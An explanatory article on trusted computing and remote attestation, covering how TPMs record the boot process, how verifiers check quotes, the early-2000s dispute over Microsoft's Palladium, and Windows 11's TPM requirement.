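# Trusted computing and remote attestation as a means of controlling what personal computers run

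## How a computer proves to someone else what it is running

Trusted computing is a family of hardware and software techniques that make a computer's state checkable and hide some of its secrets even from its owner. Its most contested technique is remote attestation, in which a device's hardware signs a statement about the software the device has started and the device sends it to somebody else. A bank could use such statements to turn away computers with altered operating systems. The statement would look the same whether an intruder altered the system or the owner did so on purpose, so the bank could turn away either computer.

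In a personal computer, a security component called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores keys, records what the computer started and signs that record. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the standard, and its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard. Others are firmware that runs on the main processor in a protected mode, and Microsoft's Pluton design builds the security processor into the main chip. Most recent PCs have a TPM in some form because, according to Hackaday's *Embedded TPM*, modern Windows versions require one to install.

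The TPM is useful because it is isolated from the rest of the computer, whatever form it takes. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) specifies that the rest of the computer can reach the TPM only through a fixed set of commands. Software on the main processor can use these commands to add an entry to the TPM's record or read the record, but not to erase an entry.

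### Recording the start-up

The operating system's own report of what it is running is not reliable evidence. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* explains that a rootkit, malware that loads before the antivirus software and has full privileges, can make an infected machine look healthy to any program that checks. The evidence has to come from code that ran before anything an attacker could have replaced. Measured boot provides it by recording a fingerprint of each program as the computer starts, without blocking any of them.

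The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing one character of the file produces a very different string, and finding two files with the same string is impractical by design.

When the computer is switched on, the processor first runs a small piece of code stored at a fixed location. This code hashes the next program, sends the hash to the TPM and only then hands over control. The next program does the same for its successor, and so on up to the operating system's kernel (its core) and the first drivers. The order matters because a malicious boot loader could send the TPM a false hash of the kernel, but the program before it would already have recorded the boot loader's own hash.

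The TPM keeps these records in platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a value of its choosing into one of them. It can only "extend" the register, and *Windows Measured Boot* writes out the rule, which with SHA-256 comes to:

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the program's hash)

So one fixed-size register can record any number of programs, and its final value depends on all of them and on their order. The registers that record start-up reset only when the machine restarts.

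Real values are 64 hexadecimal digits long, so this simplified example uses three-digit fingerprints. Instead of using SHA-256, the computer writes the old register value and the new fingerprint side by side as one six-digit number, divides it by 997 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 000. The table shows two start-ups of the same machine, the second with an altered boot loader.

| Program started | Original fingerprint | Register afterwards | Fingerprint in the altered start-up | Register afterwards |
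|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 085 | 324 | 619 | 858 |
| Kernel | 730 | 705 | 730 | 313 |

In the original start-up, the boot loader changes the register from 412 to 324, the remainder when 412,085 is divided by 997. The kernel then changes it to 705, the remainder when 324,730 is divided by 997. The altered boot loader leaves 858 instead of 324, and the register ends at 313 even though the kernel is the same, because the change carries forward through every later step. Running the original kernel before the original boot loader would leave 001.

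In the toy version, the altered boot loader could hide the change by adding one more entry. Extending 313 with the invented fingerprint 763 gives the remainder of 313,763, which is 705 again, and anyone can find 763 with a little arithmetic. Real systems use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 because finding the equivalent value would take an infeasible amount of computation.

A final value of 313 shows that the start-up differed from the expected one, but not how. The computer also keeps an event log, an ordinary list of the programs it started, with details such as each file's path and fingerprint. The log needs no protection of its own, for reasons covered in the next stage.

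### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose an employee's laptop asks for files on a company server. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual terms for the roles involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as RFC 9334. The laptop is the attester, which produces evidence about itself. A verifier checks the evidence and judges whether the laptop passes. The company's server is the relying party, which uses that judgement to grant or refuse the request.

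The verifier first sends the laptop a new random number. The laptop passes it to the TPM, which signs a message, called a quote, containing the number and the current register values. Without the random number, malware could save a quote from a clean start-up and present it later. The laptop then returns the quote, the event log and a certificate for the signing key.

The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and then replays the log. It repeats the extend calculation on the logged fingerprints in order and compares the result with the value the TPM signed. In the toy example, malware might edit the log to show the original boot loader, 085. The replay would then give 705 while the quote contained 313, and the verifier would reject the evidence. If the malware leaves the log alone, the replay matches, but the log now contains 619, which the verifier does not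 find among its reference values, the fingerprints of known-good software.

Matching every program by its exact fingerprint is laborious because each update produces a new one. The specification also allows the computer to record who signed a program, so that a verifier can accept everything from a given publisher. But accepting programs by publisher makes it harder to withdraw approval from one faulty version, so the Trusted Computing Group expects systems to record both the signer and the program's details.

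Finally, the relying party decides by its own rules whether to give full access, limited access or none. A company might refuse a healthy laptop because the laptop belongs to someone else. Birkholz and colleagues describe attestation as a test for whether a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The mathematics establishes which software started, but people elsewhere decide whether that software is acceptable.

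Most relying parties have a verifier appraise the evidence for them. A 2026 draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, on a standard format for reference values, calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence itself. Microsoft runs a verifier for Windows, and Intel offers one called Trust Authority. A bank or employer that uses such a service also adopts its list of known-good software, unless it has the means to write its own policy.

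The route the evidence takes also affects how much others learn about the device. In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the device sends the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier, so the relying party may see exactly which software versions the device runs. An attacker could use the same information to choose which weaknesses to target.

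According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, every server in its Azure cloud must pass attestation before it can handle customers' data. If the boot log shows tampering or a bad factory setting, the system cuts off all communication with the server until staff have investigated. This is attestation at its least controversial, because Microsoft owns the servers, writes the policy and bears the consequences of a refusal. No rules are being enforced against an unwilling owner, as they could be on a personal computer, where those three roles can belong to different parties.

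### The keys and the owner's privacy

All of this depends on the verifier's confidence that a real TPM made the signature. That confidence starts with the endorsement key, which is unique to each TPM. The TPM derives the key from a secret seed, and the maker issues a certificate for its public half. The private half stays inside the TPM. An owner who could copy it out could sign any register values on any machine. Birkholz and colleagues therefore write that in many cases the user or owner "must not be able to modify or extract keys" from the part of the device that attests. Owners can generate a substitute key in software, but a verifier has no reason to trust it without the maker's certificate.

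TPMs sign quotes with separate attestation keys, and an owner can have many. The endorsement key would also work, but it never changes, so a bank, an employer and a games company could compare records and recognise the same computer. The TPM puts a fixed marker at the start of every message it generates about its own state, and it will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that begins with that marker. Malware therefore cannot write a false quote and have the TPM sign it.

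A new attestation key must be linked to a genuine TPM, and it is hard to do this without revealing which TPM it is. If every TPM held the same secret key, verifiers could not tell one from another. Camenisch (2007) rejects this approach in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* because if anyone extracted and published that key, verifiers could no longer tell real TPMs from fakes. Designers settled on two other solutions.

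One method uses a certifying intermediary, which older documents call a Privacy CA. The TPM creates an attestation key, and the computer sends the public half to the intermediary along with the endorsement certificate. The intermediary sends back an encrypted challenge that the TPM can open only if it holds both the matching endorsement key and the new attestation key. If the computer returns the right answer, the intermediary certifies the attestation key. The certificate shows verifiers that the key belongs to a genuine TPM without revealing which one. Windows uses a similar process, in which a PC sends Microsoft's service its signed register values and a certificate for the attestation key.

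The intermediary is the weak point because it has to be available whenever somebody needs a new key, yet be as secure as a certificate authority that normally works offline. It also has records of which attestation key belongs to which TPM. If it shares them with a verifier, or a thief steals them, the TPMs are no longer anonymous.

The other answer, direct anonymous attestation, removes the need to trust the intermediary with that knowledge. It rests on a method of proving that one knows a secret number without revealing it. A small example of the method, using remainders on division by 23 and powers of 2, goes like this:

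1. The prover's secret is 7. The public value is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13.
2. The prover picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
3. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3.
4. The prover computes 4 − 3 × 7 = −17. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so this is the same as 5, and the prover sends 5.
5. The verifier computes 2⁵ × 13³, which leaves 16, the number from step 2.

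With numbers hundreds of digits long, only somebody who knows the secret can answer reliably, and the random number from step 2 hides the secret in the answer. Direct anonymous attestation builds on this kind of proof. An issuer signs a certificate on a secret *f* inside the TPM without seeing *f*. Later the TPM proves to a verifier that it holds such a certificate on *f*, without revealing either. The verifier learns only that the TPM belongs to the group of genuine TPMs.

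Perfect anonymity would also protect stolen keys, so the TPM must reveal one more number, ζ*ᶠ*, where ζ is a base that the two sides agree on. If somebody extracts and publishes a TPM's secret, any verifier can compute the corresponding number and reject it. The owner's privacy depends on how ζ is chosen. With a fresh random base each time, a verifier cannot link one visit to another. If a verifier insists on a base derived from its own name, it can recognise a returning TPM, but two verifiers with different bases still cannot match their records. Camenisch leaves this choice to each verifier's risk policy, and adds that compromised software on the computer can still destroy the anonymity by attaching an identifier to every message.

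Researchers later found a flaw in the original protocol that even a passive eavesdropper could exploit, and proposed a fix. Low uptake may be the bigger practical limit, because the security-evaluation profile for PC TPMs has treated direct anonymous attestation as optional since 2021.

### Blocking, recording, sealing and reporting

People often run together four functions that the altered boot loader from the toy example can pull apart.

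With Secure Boot, the computer's firmware will not start a boot loader that lacks a signature from an accepted key, and the start-up ends there. Secure Boot does not need a TPM and does not report the result to anyone. It is on by default in PCs that Microsoft certifies for Windows, and Microsoft's certificate is among those the firmware accepts.

Measured boot would let the changed software run. The TPM would hold a measurement of 313 instead of 705, and the owner would notice nothing. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a platform "may enter any state possible", including insecure ones, as long as it reports them accurately.

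A program can seal a key inside the TPM so that the key is released only if the registers hold a particular value. Software that has been changed can still run, but it can't get the key. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, uses sealing to unlock a drive automatically after a normal start-up. If the registers hold a different value, the automatic unlocking fails. The check involves no outside party. Schoen's *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives the example of a private diary that only the original software on the original computer can open. A virus could copy the encrypted file but not read it.

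Remote attestation reports the boot loader but does not stop it from running. The consequences come when a server refuses to deal with the machine. Even the verifier only supplies information. On Windows, separate management software controlled by the employer decides how to respond. Microsoft ships the reporting feature switched off, and it stays off until such software or an antivirus vendor turns it on.

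These functions are more powerful together than alone. Azure's verifier, for instance, checks that Secure Boot is on and that its list of accepted keys is the right one. An owner can still switch Secure Boot off, but then loses access to any service that requires proof that it is on.

### What a quote leaves out

A quote describes how the computer started up. The random number proves only that the TPM signed the quote recently, so a quote signed in the afternoon may carry register values measured that morning. Secure Boot's protection ends once the Windows kernel has loaded, and the measurements that Windows sends for a health check cover the start-up sequence. An intruder who breaks in later through the web browser leaves those registers unchanged.

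RFC 9334 describes a longer chain of measurement, in which the kernel goes on to measure each application. The list of known-good software then has to cover everything people legitimately run. Microsoft's experience with Device Guard, a Windows feature that allows only approved programs, suggests how hard that is. Microsoft recommends it for cash registers, kiosks and tightly managed desktops, and warns that it is difficult to enforce on machines whose users install their own software, as the owners of nearly all private PCs do.

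The fingerprint of a general-purpose program does not show what the program is being used for. A Python interpreter, which runs whatever script the user gives it, has the same fingerprint whether the script sorts photographs or attacks a hospital, so a verifier that accepts the interpreter accepts both uses. A longer list of fingerprints would not solve this. The verifier would need to measure the script and its data as well, or trust some measured program to monitor the others and report accurately. Trusted execution environments, which AI chips now also offer, narrow the task by attesting to a protected area of the processor and the code inside it. The rest of the machine and its owner are shut out of that area.

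As Schoen points out, a hash distinguishes one program from another but does not show how good either one is. Software on the approved list may have a security hole that nobody has found yet.

Finally, a TPM only records the measurements that other components send it. The endorsement certificate shows that the TPM is genuine, but not that it sits in the computer supposedly being reported on, or that the measurements came from that computer's first code. A second certificate, from the computer's manufacturer, can certify that the TPM was connected to that computer when it left the factory. If the TPM is a separate chip, someone who opens the case and controls the wiring could in principle send it the "good" fingerprints while the processor runs something else. A remote hacker can't do this, but an owner with enough skill and motive can. The TPM specification guarantees resistance only to the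 physical attacks that a chip's security evaluation covers.

### Five questions for any scheme

Attestation can serve a computer's owner or constrain them, using the same chip and messages. Whether it serves or constrains them depends on the arrangements around the chip, which a reader can identify by asking five questions.

1. Who holds the keys? The TPM's maker certifies the endorsement key, somebody chooses the signatures that Secure Boot accepts, and a verifier signs its results. On many PCs the owner can replace the Secure Boot keys. No owner can issue a maker's certificate.
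2. What does the scheme measure? It may cover the firmware alone, the whole start-up, a single protected program or the work the machine is doing. Control over a particular use of a computer needs evidence about that use, and a record of the start-up does not contain it.
3. Who can refuse what? Secure Boot can refuse to start a program on the machine itself. A relying party can refuse only what it supplies, such as a connection, a file or a decryption key, and a program that needs nothing from outside gives it no leverage.
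4. What does it cost the owner to decline? An owner can switch attestation off but cannot make the TPM report a false state. Defenders of the design call it voluntary for that reason. Schoen replies that services can attach so much to a successful attestation that owners come under enormous pressure to give one. Losing one online game and losing one's bank are very different prices.
5. How well has the scheme held against owners? A defence that stops malware may fail against a person who has the device on a desk, unlimited time and a reason to open it. Birkholz and colleagues describe protection that ranges from ordinary separation between programs up to special hardware that withstands attackers who cut open the chip or disturb its power supply, and a scheme meant to bind unwilling owners needs to be near the expensive end of that range.

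## Microsoft's Palladium and the dispute over "treacherous computing"

The public argument over attestation began in June 2002, when *Newsweek* revealed that Microsoft was working on a project called Palladium. Microsoft planned to add a protected area to Windows PCs, where selected programs could run isolated from everything else on the machine and prove their identity to other computers. It renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in January 2003 and meant to ship it with the next version of Windows, but people kept using the older name.

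The TPM came out of a separate effort, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), which Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft had founded in 1999 to write a common standard for a security chip. By 2002 IBM was selling laptops that contained one. The Trusted Computing Group took over the alliance's work in April 2003. Palladium needed a newer version of the chip, as well as redesigned processors, memory controllers, graphics hardware and keyboard connections. Critics often treated the two projects as one, and much of the dispute was about whether that was fair.

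### What Palladium would have added

*A Trusted Open Platform* (2003), by England, Lampson and three other Microsoft engineers, explained the reasoning behind Palladium. A mass-market operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and a single mistake in it can let a virus bypass every password and file permission. Games consoles and set-top boxes avoid the problem by running only approved software, which makes them far less flexible than a PC. The engineers wanted comparable protection on a machine that could still run any software.

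Their answer was to run two systems side by side. Windows would carry on as before, with all its drivers and applications. Next to it, a small kernel called the nexus would host small programs called agents, and a thin layer of software would keep the two sides apart. In its technical FAQ on the project, Microsoft (2003) listed four groups of features that agents could use. An agent for approving bank payments shows what each would do:

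- Process isolation would wall off the agent's memory, so that a virus in control of Windows could not read or change it.
- A secure path to the user would carry keystrokes straight to the agent and the agent's output straight to the screen. A keylogger would record nothing, and malware could not show the customer one amount while sending another.
- Sealed storage would encrypt the customer's bank key so that only this agent, on this computer, could recover it.
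- Attestation would let the bank check that the payment order came from the genuine agent.

In his 2003 paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Schoen accepted that all four features could stop real attacks. But they could also work against the computer's owner. Isolation, for example, would prevent the owner from copying a decrypted film out of memory. This made the features attractive for digital rights management (DRM), the technology publishers use to limit what customers do with films, music and documents.

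Schoen singled out attestation because DRM depends on it. A film company cannot know that a customer's player will enforce its rules unless it can identify the player before sending the film. Without attestation, the customer could substitute a player that saves an ordinary copy, and the other three features would not protect that copy.

### The critics' case

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, published the first version of his FAQ within days of the *Newsweek* article. In the revised version, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) argued that the technology would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software.

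In Anderson's account of remote censorship, a media player or word processor takes its rules from a server that its publisher controls. Sealed storage prevents other programs from opening its files, and the computer's owner can't modify the program without losing access to them. The publisher can then add a blacklist to the rules, and every copy of the program will block or delete whatever is on the list. Anderson expected the music industry to use this first, against pirated songs. He expected a police force to then get an order against a child-abuse image or a sabotage manual, and litigants to follow with libel and copyright cases. Eventually, he thought, a dictator's secret police would delete everything a dissident had ever written.

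Anderson's argument about lock-in was economic. In 2003, a law firm that wanted to replace Microsoft Office with a free rival had only to install the software, train its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would also need signed permission from each of them before it could move those files. Anderson cited economists' finding that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to leave, so Microsoft had a strong incentive to raise that cost. Owners could switch the technology off, but they would lose the keys to their files and bank accounts. He warned that by 2008 the consequences of switching it off might be "simply intolerable".

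Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, preferred the name "treacherous computing". His October 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* argued that the plan would make computers systematically disobey their owners. Much of the essay is about documents. It warns that a manager could give a risky order in an email that vanishes after two weeks, leaving the employee with no proof of it, and that a reporter who received a leaked memo would be unable to open it. He also feared that some versions of the technology would accept only authorised operating systems, which would shut out free ones such as GNU/Linux. He called for organised opposition because he didn't expect individual refusals to help much. If the latest Word documents opened only on the new machines, many people would switch to those machines.

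Schoen was more restrained in his criticism, telling readers that the hardware did not need to stop any program from running and had no built-in mechanism for spying. He objected to attestation because it would give companies a reliable way to tell which program people are using, and without one they cannot force people to use a particular program. Some banks at the time said they required Internet Explorer, but customers set other browsers to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. Programmers had also worked out how Windows file servers communicate and written a free substitute, Samba, which Windows PCs treated as a Windows server. A server or program that required attestation could prevent both.

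A year later, in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, Schoen (2004) added an argument that does not assume any company has bad intentions. Somebody has to study each operating system before a verifier can accept it, and demonstrating that a new one is secure might cost millions of dollars. Service providers will start with the popular systems. A minor system that has not been accepted loses users, which makes it even less worth checking. Without attestation, its developers can solve compatibility problems through their own efforts, as Samba's developers did. With attestation, the decision and some of the cost shift to service providers, who have the least reason to support a minor system.

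In the draft principles Schoen was commenting on, the Trusted Computing Group acknowledged the argument that its technology would "significantly alter the balance of power in practice", and did not really deny it. The group also condemned using market power to force the TPM on people. But as Schoen read the draft, an industry could still do so if it considered this "a necessary component of remaining in business", and most companies describe their controversial decisions in those terms.

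### The replies from Microsoft and IBM

David Safford, an IBM researcher writing in a personal capacity, checked the critics' claims on a PC that had the chip. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, Safford (2002) found several of them wrong. The chip only responds to requests and cannot execute anything, whereas Anderson's first FAQ described it as taking charge when the PC starts, and executing and checking each component in turn. Anderson had also described lists of approved hardware and revoked serial numbers, neither of which was in the specification. In the 2003 version of the FAQ, he calls the chip a "passive monitoring component", but presents this as a change in the design rather than a correction.

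Safford argued that the chip protects its owner's private keys and sealed data from viruses. He personally thought DRM was "stupid", but compared blaming the chip for it to banning encryption because terrorists use it.

He also thought the chip was badly suited to DRM, because its designers had not tried to make it withstand physical attacks by its owner. IBM had not recorded the endorsement keys of the chips it sold, because no customer had asked it to, and therefore could not vouch for a chip to a third party.

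Microsoft and IBM both stressed that owners could decline to use the technology. In *Trusted Computing and Linux* (2005), IBM engineers Hall, Lendacky and two colleagues wrote that a TPM typically left the factory disabled and that the owner had to turn it on. England and colleagues described finer choices for Palladium users, who could use sealed storage without attestation or attest only to parties they chose.

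Critics charged that Palladium would force people to run approved software. Microsoft answered that the nexus would take no part in starting Windows and so could not block an operating system, a driver or an ordinary program. Anyone could write an agent without Microsoft's approval, and only the user would decide which agents ran. Microsoft said it was "firmly opposed" to putting policing functions into PCs, but conceded that an application could require a signed licence before it would run. The two sides therefore agreed on more than their tone suggests. Palladium had no censorship mechanism, as Microsoft said, but if an application contained one, Palladium would have made it much harder for the owner to remove.

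The security case for Palladium was serious. England and colleagues pointed out that a bank could not tell a payment made by its customer from one made by malware posing as the customer. With Palladium, an agent could show the customer the exact transaction, get their approval over the secure path and attest to the result. A server could also reject a login from unknown software, even if it had the right password.

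Anderson objected that viruses exploit scripting features in ordinary programs, which Palladium would not fix. Microsoft agreed in its FAQ that viruses would still run in the main part of Windows and that people would still need antivirus software, although that software could use Palladium to protect itself. Palladium would therefore have protected only certain secrets and transactions on an infected PC, without removing the infection.

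An unsigned blog made the best economic argument for attestation. Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) objected that Schoen was comparing restricted services with unrestricted versions of the same services. It argued that some services might not exist unless the provider could protect its data, and that customers who disliked the terms could do without those services. This argument is persuasive for a new film service but much weaker for a bank or a government office that people already depend on.

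### Owner override

Schoen proposed keeping attestation but letting the owner falsify it. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) included an early sketch of the idea, and Schoen's *Linux Journal* column *Give TCPA an Owner Override* gave the most exact version. Under the proposal, an owner physically at the computer could make the TPM sign register values of the owner's choice as if they were real.

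In the toy example of measured boot, an altered boot loader produced a final value of 313 instead of the 705 the verifier expected. With an override, an owner who installed that boot loader on purpose could have the TPM sign 705, supply a matching event log, and pass. A virus that installed the same boot loader could not do this, because it could not prove that the owner was present. Attestation would then still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge, but the owner could hide deliberate ones.

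Schoen expects virus detection to keep working under the override. A company could also still control its employees' PCs, because it owns them and holds the override credentials. The override would defeat DRM, forced upgrades and attempts to lock out rival programs, which was the purpose of the proposal.

Schoen admitted other losses. Games companies would be unable to use attestation against cheats, nor could projects such as SETI@home, which send calculations to volunteers' computers, use it to guarantee honest results or keep data secret from the volunteers. What he called "paternalist" policies, which protect users from their own mistakes, would remain hard to enforce.

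The two groups differ in whether the scheme has to guard against the owner. When the owner and the verifier want the same thing, a scheme still works if the owner can override it. Endpoint control, the power of someone other than the owner to decide what a device may run, is by definition for cases where the two disagree, so it needs hardware without an override.

Schoen reported that the companies in the Trusted Computing Group had "resisted" the idea. Unlimited Freedom compared it to fixing cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them, and said it would make more sense to drop attestation altogether. Dropping it would go too far, because an owner checking machines remotely still benefits from reports that malware can't forge.

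But Schoen's list leaves out a loss. A thief with a stolen bank password could use the override on their own computer to imitate the bank's approved software. The bank could defend itself by registering each customer's TPM in advance, though this would somewhat reduce privacy and convenience.

In *Owner Override*, the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold (2003) argued that the override was both too weak and too strong. It was too weak because a service could give its approved program a secret, seal the secret to that program and refuse to deal with any program that lacked it. The override would not help, because it changes what the TPM reports, not which program can unseal a file. Bechtold thought it was too strong because it would disable every service that has to guard against malicious users, and he added that using it might break the laws against circumventing copy protection.

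As an alternative, Bechtold suggested a legal rule under which services would receive true reports but could refuse a customer only for security reasons. AOL, for instance, could turn away an insecure messaging program but not one from Yahoo that was as secure as its own. He conceded that companies could easily pass off commercial motives as security concerns.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2004) proposed a compromise that would have let customers send a bank a false report while keeping the true one recoverable. If a customer later sued over a loss, the TPM's maker could help the court decrypt the true report, and a customer who had used unsupported software would bear the loss. The TPM standard never included any form of override.

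### The Hollings bill and the war on general computation

The defenders' appeal to choice would have meant little if the law had required the technology. In March 2002, Senator Ernest "Fritz" Hollings introduced the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act. The bill would have banned the sale of digital media devices, a term broad enough to cover PCs, unless they included government-approved copy protection. If manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups had failed to agree on a standard within a year, the Federal Communications Commission would have set one.

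The bill, which failed, did not mention the TPM, but Anderson called the TPM the "Fritz chip" after the bill's sponsor, and Stallman cited the bill as a sign that people might lose the right to refuse. Microsoft contrasted Palladium with proposals to put compulsory monitoring into every machine.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist who had worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that demands like this would come back. His 2011 Berlin talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*, started from the fact that a PC can run any program anyone can write. Engineers do not know how to build a computer that runs every program except those a legislator dislikes. The closest they can get is an ordinary computer with supervising software that its owner cannot see or remove.

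Doctorow expected the copyright dispute to be the first of many. He predicted similar demands from people worried about software-controlled radios, self-driving cars and 3D printers, and thought some of their fears would be reasonable. His technical argument is sound and resembles the problem with the Python interpreter, whose fingerprint does not show what a script will do. His political argument has also held up fairly well. Recent US proposals to build checks into AI chips, for example, concern national security rather than copyright.

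### What came of the predictions

Palladium never shipped. Microsoft demonstrated it in May 2003 and gave developers a preview that autumn, but in 2004 it announced a redesign because customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs. Because the design left ordinary Windows as it was, Microsoft could promise that existing programs would keep working, but those programs gained nothing until their developers moved the sensitive parts into agents. The secure path from the keyboard also had cost and usability problems.

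By 2005 Microsoft was struggling to finish Windows Vista, and it cut the project down to what became BitLocker disk encryption. The outcry probably contributed, but the recorded reasons mostly concern engineering and deadlines.

| Prediction | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Services will turn away owners who change their software | Schoen | True for some phone apps and PC games |
| Publishers will send protected films only to players that owners cannot tamper with | Anderson | Largely true for the highest-quality video, but without the TPM |
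| Rival programs will be unable to read Word files | Anderson, Stallman | False for ordinary files |
| Authorities will erase documents on PCs by remote command | Anderson, Stallman | Did not happen through trusted computing |
| Computers may refuse free operating systems | Stallman | False for most PCs, true for many phones and other locked devices |
| Turning the technology off may be intolerable by 2008 | Anderson | False by that date |
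| The TPM is poorly suited to DRM | Safford | True |
| Attestation will be among the last parts to arrive | Unlimited Freedom | True for home PCs |
| Palladium will ship with the next Windows | Microsoft | False |

Anderson's date was much too early. Hall and colleagues expected people to buy 20 million computers with TPMs in 2005 but leave most of the chips unused. Windows did not require a TPM until Windows 11, in 2021.

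The critics' predictions about PCs came closest to being right for video. On PCs, Netflix and other streaming services offer 4K films only if the graphics hardware decrypts the picture and sends it to the display encrypted, so the owner's software never handles a copy it could save. Licensed software for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs depended on SGX, a trusted execution environment in Intel's processors. When Intel dropped SGX from its newer consumer chips, people who bought those chips could no longer play the discs with licensed software.

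Even so, pirated 4K films are easy to find. England and colleagues warned in 2003 that distributors of copy-protected entertainment must assume that some customers' machines are compromised and that those customers can redistribute the content.

The prediction about remote erasure did not come true on PCs. In 2009, however, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles after a dispute over rights. It did not need attestation to do this because it already controlled the Kindle's software.

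Stallman has changed his mind about the TPM twice. In a 2015 postscript to his essay, he called it "a total failure" as a platform for DRM and saw no immediate reason to keep it out of computers. The weak physical protection that Safford described probably explains part of that failure. Unlimited Freedom had identified another obstacle, the lack of a worldwide system for certifying keys.

In 2022 Stallman added that TPM 2.0 does support remote attestation, and that the threat he had described twenty years earlier was now "terrifyingly real". His example, though, came from phones, where some banks' apps will not run on modified versions of Android. Schoen had argued in 2004 that a minor system would lose out because nobody with the power to approve it would have much reason to do so. The phone example looks more like that than like the censorship Stallman and Anderson feared.

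## Windows 11's security-chip requirement and Microsoft Pluton

Windows 11, which Microsoft released in October 2021, was the first version of Windows that people could not officially install on a PC without a TPM. Microsoft's *Windows 11 System Requirements* requires TPM 2.0, firmware capable of Secure Boot, and a processor on a list that Microsoft publishes. According to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 system requirements in 2026*, the AMD processors on that list start with the second generation of Ryzen chips.

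Windows 11 requires a PC to have a TPM and support Secure Boot, but Secure Boot can be off, and a home PC doesn't have to attest to anyone to run Windows. Microsoft put attestation hardware into ordinary PCs but made little use of it there. Much of the argument since has been about what Microsoft or other companies might do with it later.

### Microsoft's reasons and how firmly it enforces the rule

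Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) defended the requirements on grounds of security, reliability and compatibility. The company added a few of Intel's seventh-generation processors to the list of supported processors, but none of AMD's first-generation Zen chips, which it had studied with AMD.

The security benefit is clearest in the PIN that many people now use to sign in to Windows. Here, as with BitLocker, the TPM serves the computer's owner. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so a thief who could copy the secret behind it to another computer could try them all almost instantly. If the TPM holds the secret, every guess must go through the TPM, which stops accepting guesses after too many failures. Matthew Garrett, a security engineer who helped bring Secure Boot support to Linux, points out that even malware in control of the Windows kernel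 cannot bypass this limit, because the kernel has no access to the TPM's code.

Microsoft also cited firmware attacks. David Weston, one of its security executives, said that 83% of businesses had experienced one and that only 29% were spending money on protection. The reverse-engineering group secret.club objected in 2021 that the figures came from Microsoft's own survey and that successful firmware attacks were incredibly rare. This was the weaker part of Microsoft's case for home users, because altered firmware would only show up in the TPM's record, and most homes have no verifier to read it.

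Microsoft has publicly refused to relax the TPM requirement, but a determined owner can get around much of it. Pureinfotech describes installing Windows 11 from a downloaded disc image, at the owner's risk, on a PC with an older TPM 1.2 and a processor that is not on the supported list. Other people alter the installer to remove the check, and secret.club accepted that Windows mostly works normally afterwards. But Windows versions since the 2024 release can't run on a processor that lacks POPCNT, an instruction that counts the ones in a binary number.

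The installer's check is ordinary software running on a machine the owner controls, so the owner can change it. Remote attestation would move the decision to somebody else's server. A person who bypasses this check may have a working copy of Windows 11 but still be unable to produce a signature from a genuine TPM.

### The PCs that could not upgrade

Free support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025. More than 61% of Windows PCs still ran it at the start of that year, according to Statcounter figures in Slashdot's *FSF Urges Moving Off Microsoft's GitHub to Protest Windows 11's Requiring TPM*. Many of those PCs could upgrade to Windows 11, but estimates of how many were ineligible vary widely. The market researcher Canalys estimated about 240 million in 2023, while Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, said about 500 million in November 2025.

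Microsoft offered home users another year of security updates for $30. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, told people to install GNU/Linux instead. *IDAD 2024* (2024), from the foundation's anti-DRM campaign Defective by Design, warned that the TPM rule would send "thousands (if not hundreds of thousands)" of working machines to landfill. That number looks low given the estimates above, although a PC without Windows updates does not have to become waste.

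The TPM requirement accounts for only part of Windows 11's hardware cut-off, although some critics attribute all of it to the TPM. Digital Citizen's *Windows 11 system requirements* says that most PCs from 2016 onwards should have TPM 2.0, either as a chip or in firmware. AMD's first Ryzen processors came out in 2017 and are not on Microsoft's list of supported processors. Many of the excluded PCs therefore probably had a suitable TPM and failed because of their processor.

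IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026), citing Statcounter, put Windows 11 at 68.93% of desktop Windows in July 2026, down almost one percentage point from June. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) reported that it was on more than 70% of Windows PCs by early October. Statcounter estimates these shares from website visits, so small monthly changes mean little. Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, attributed the recent switch mainly to the rising price of extended updates for Windows 10.

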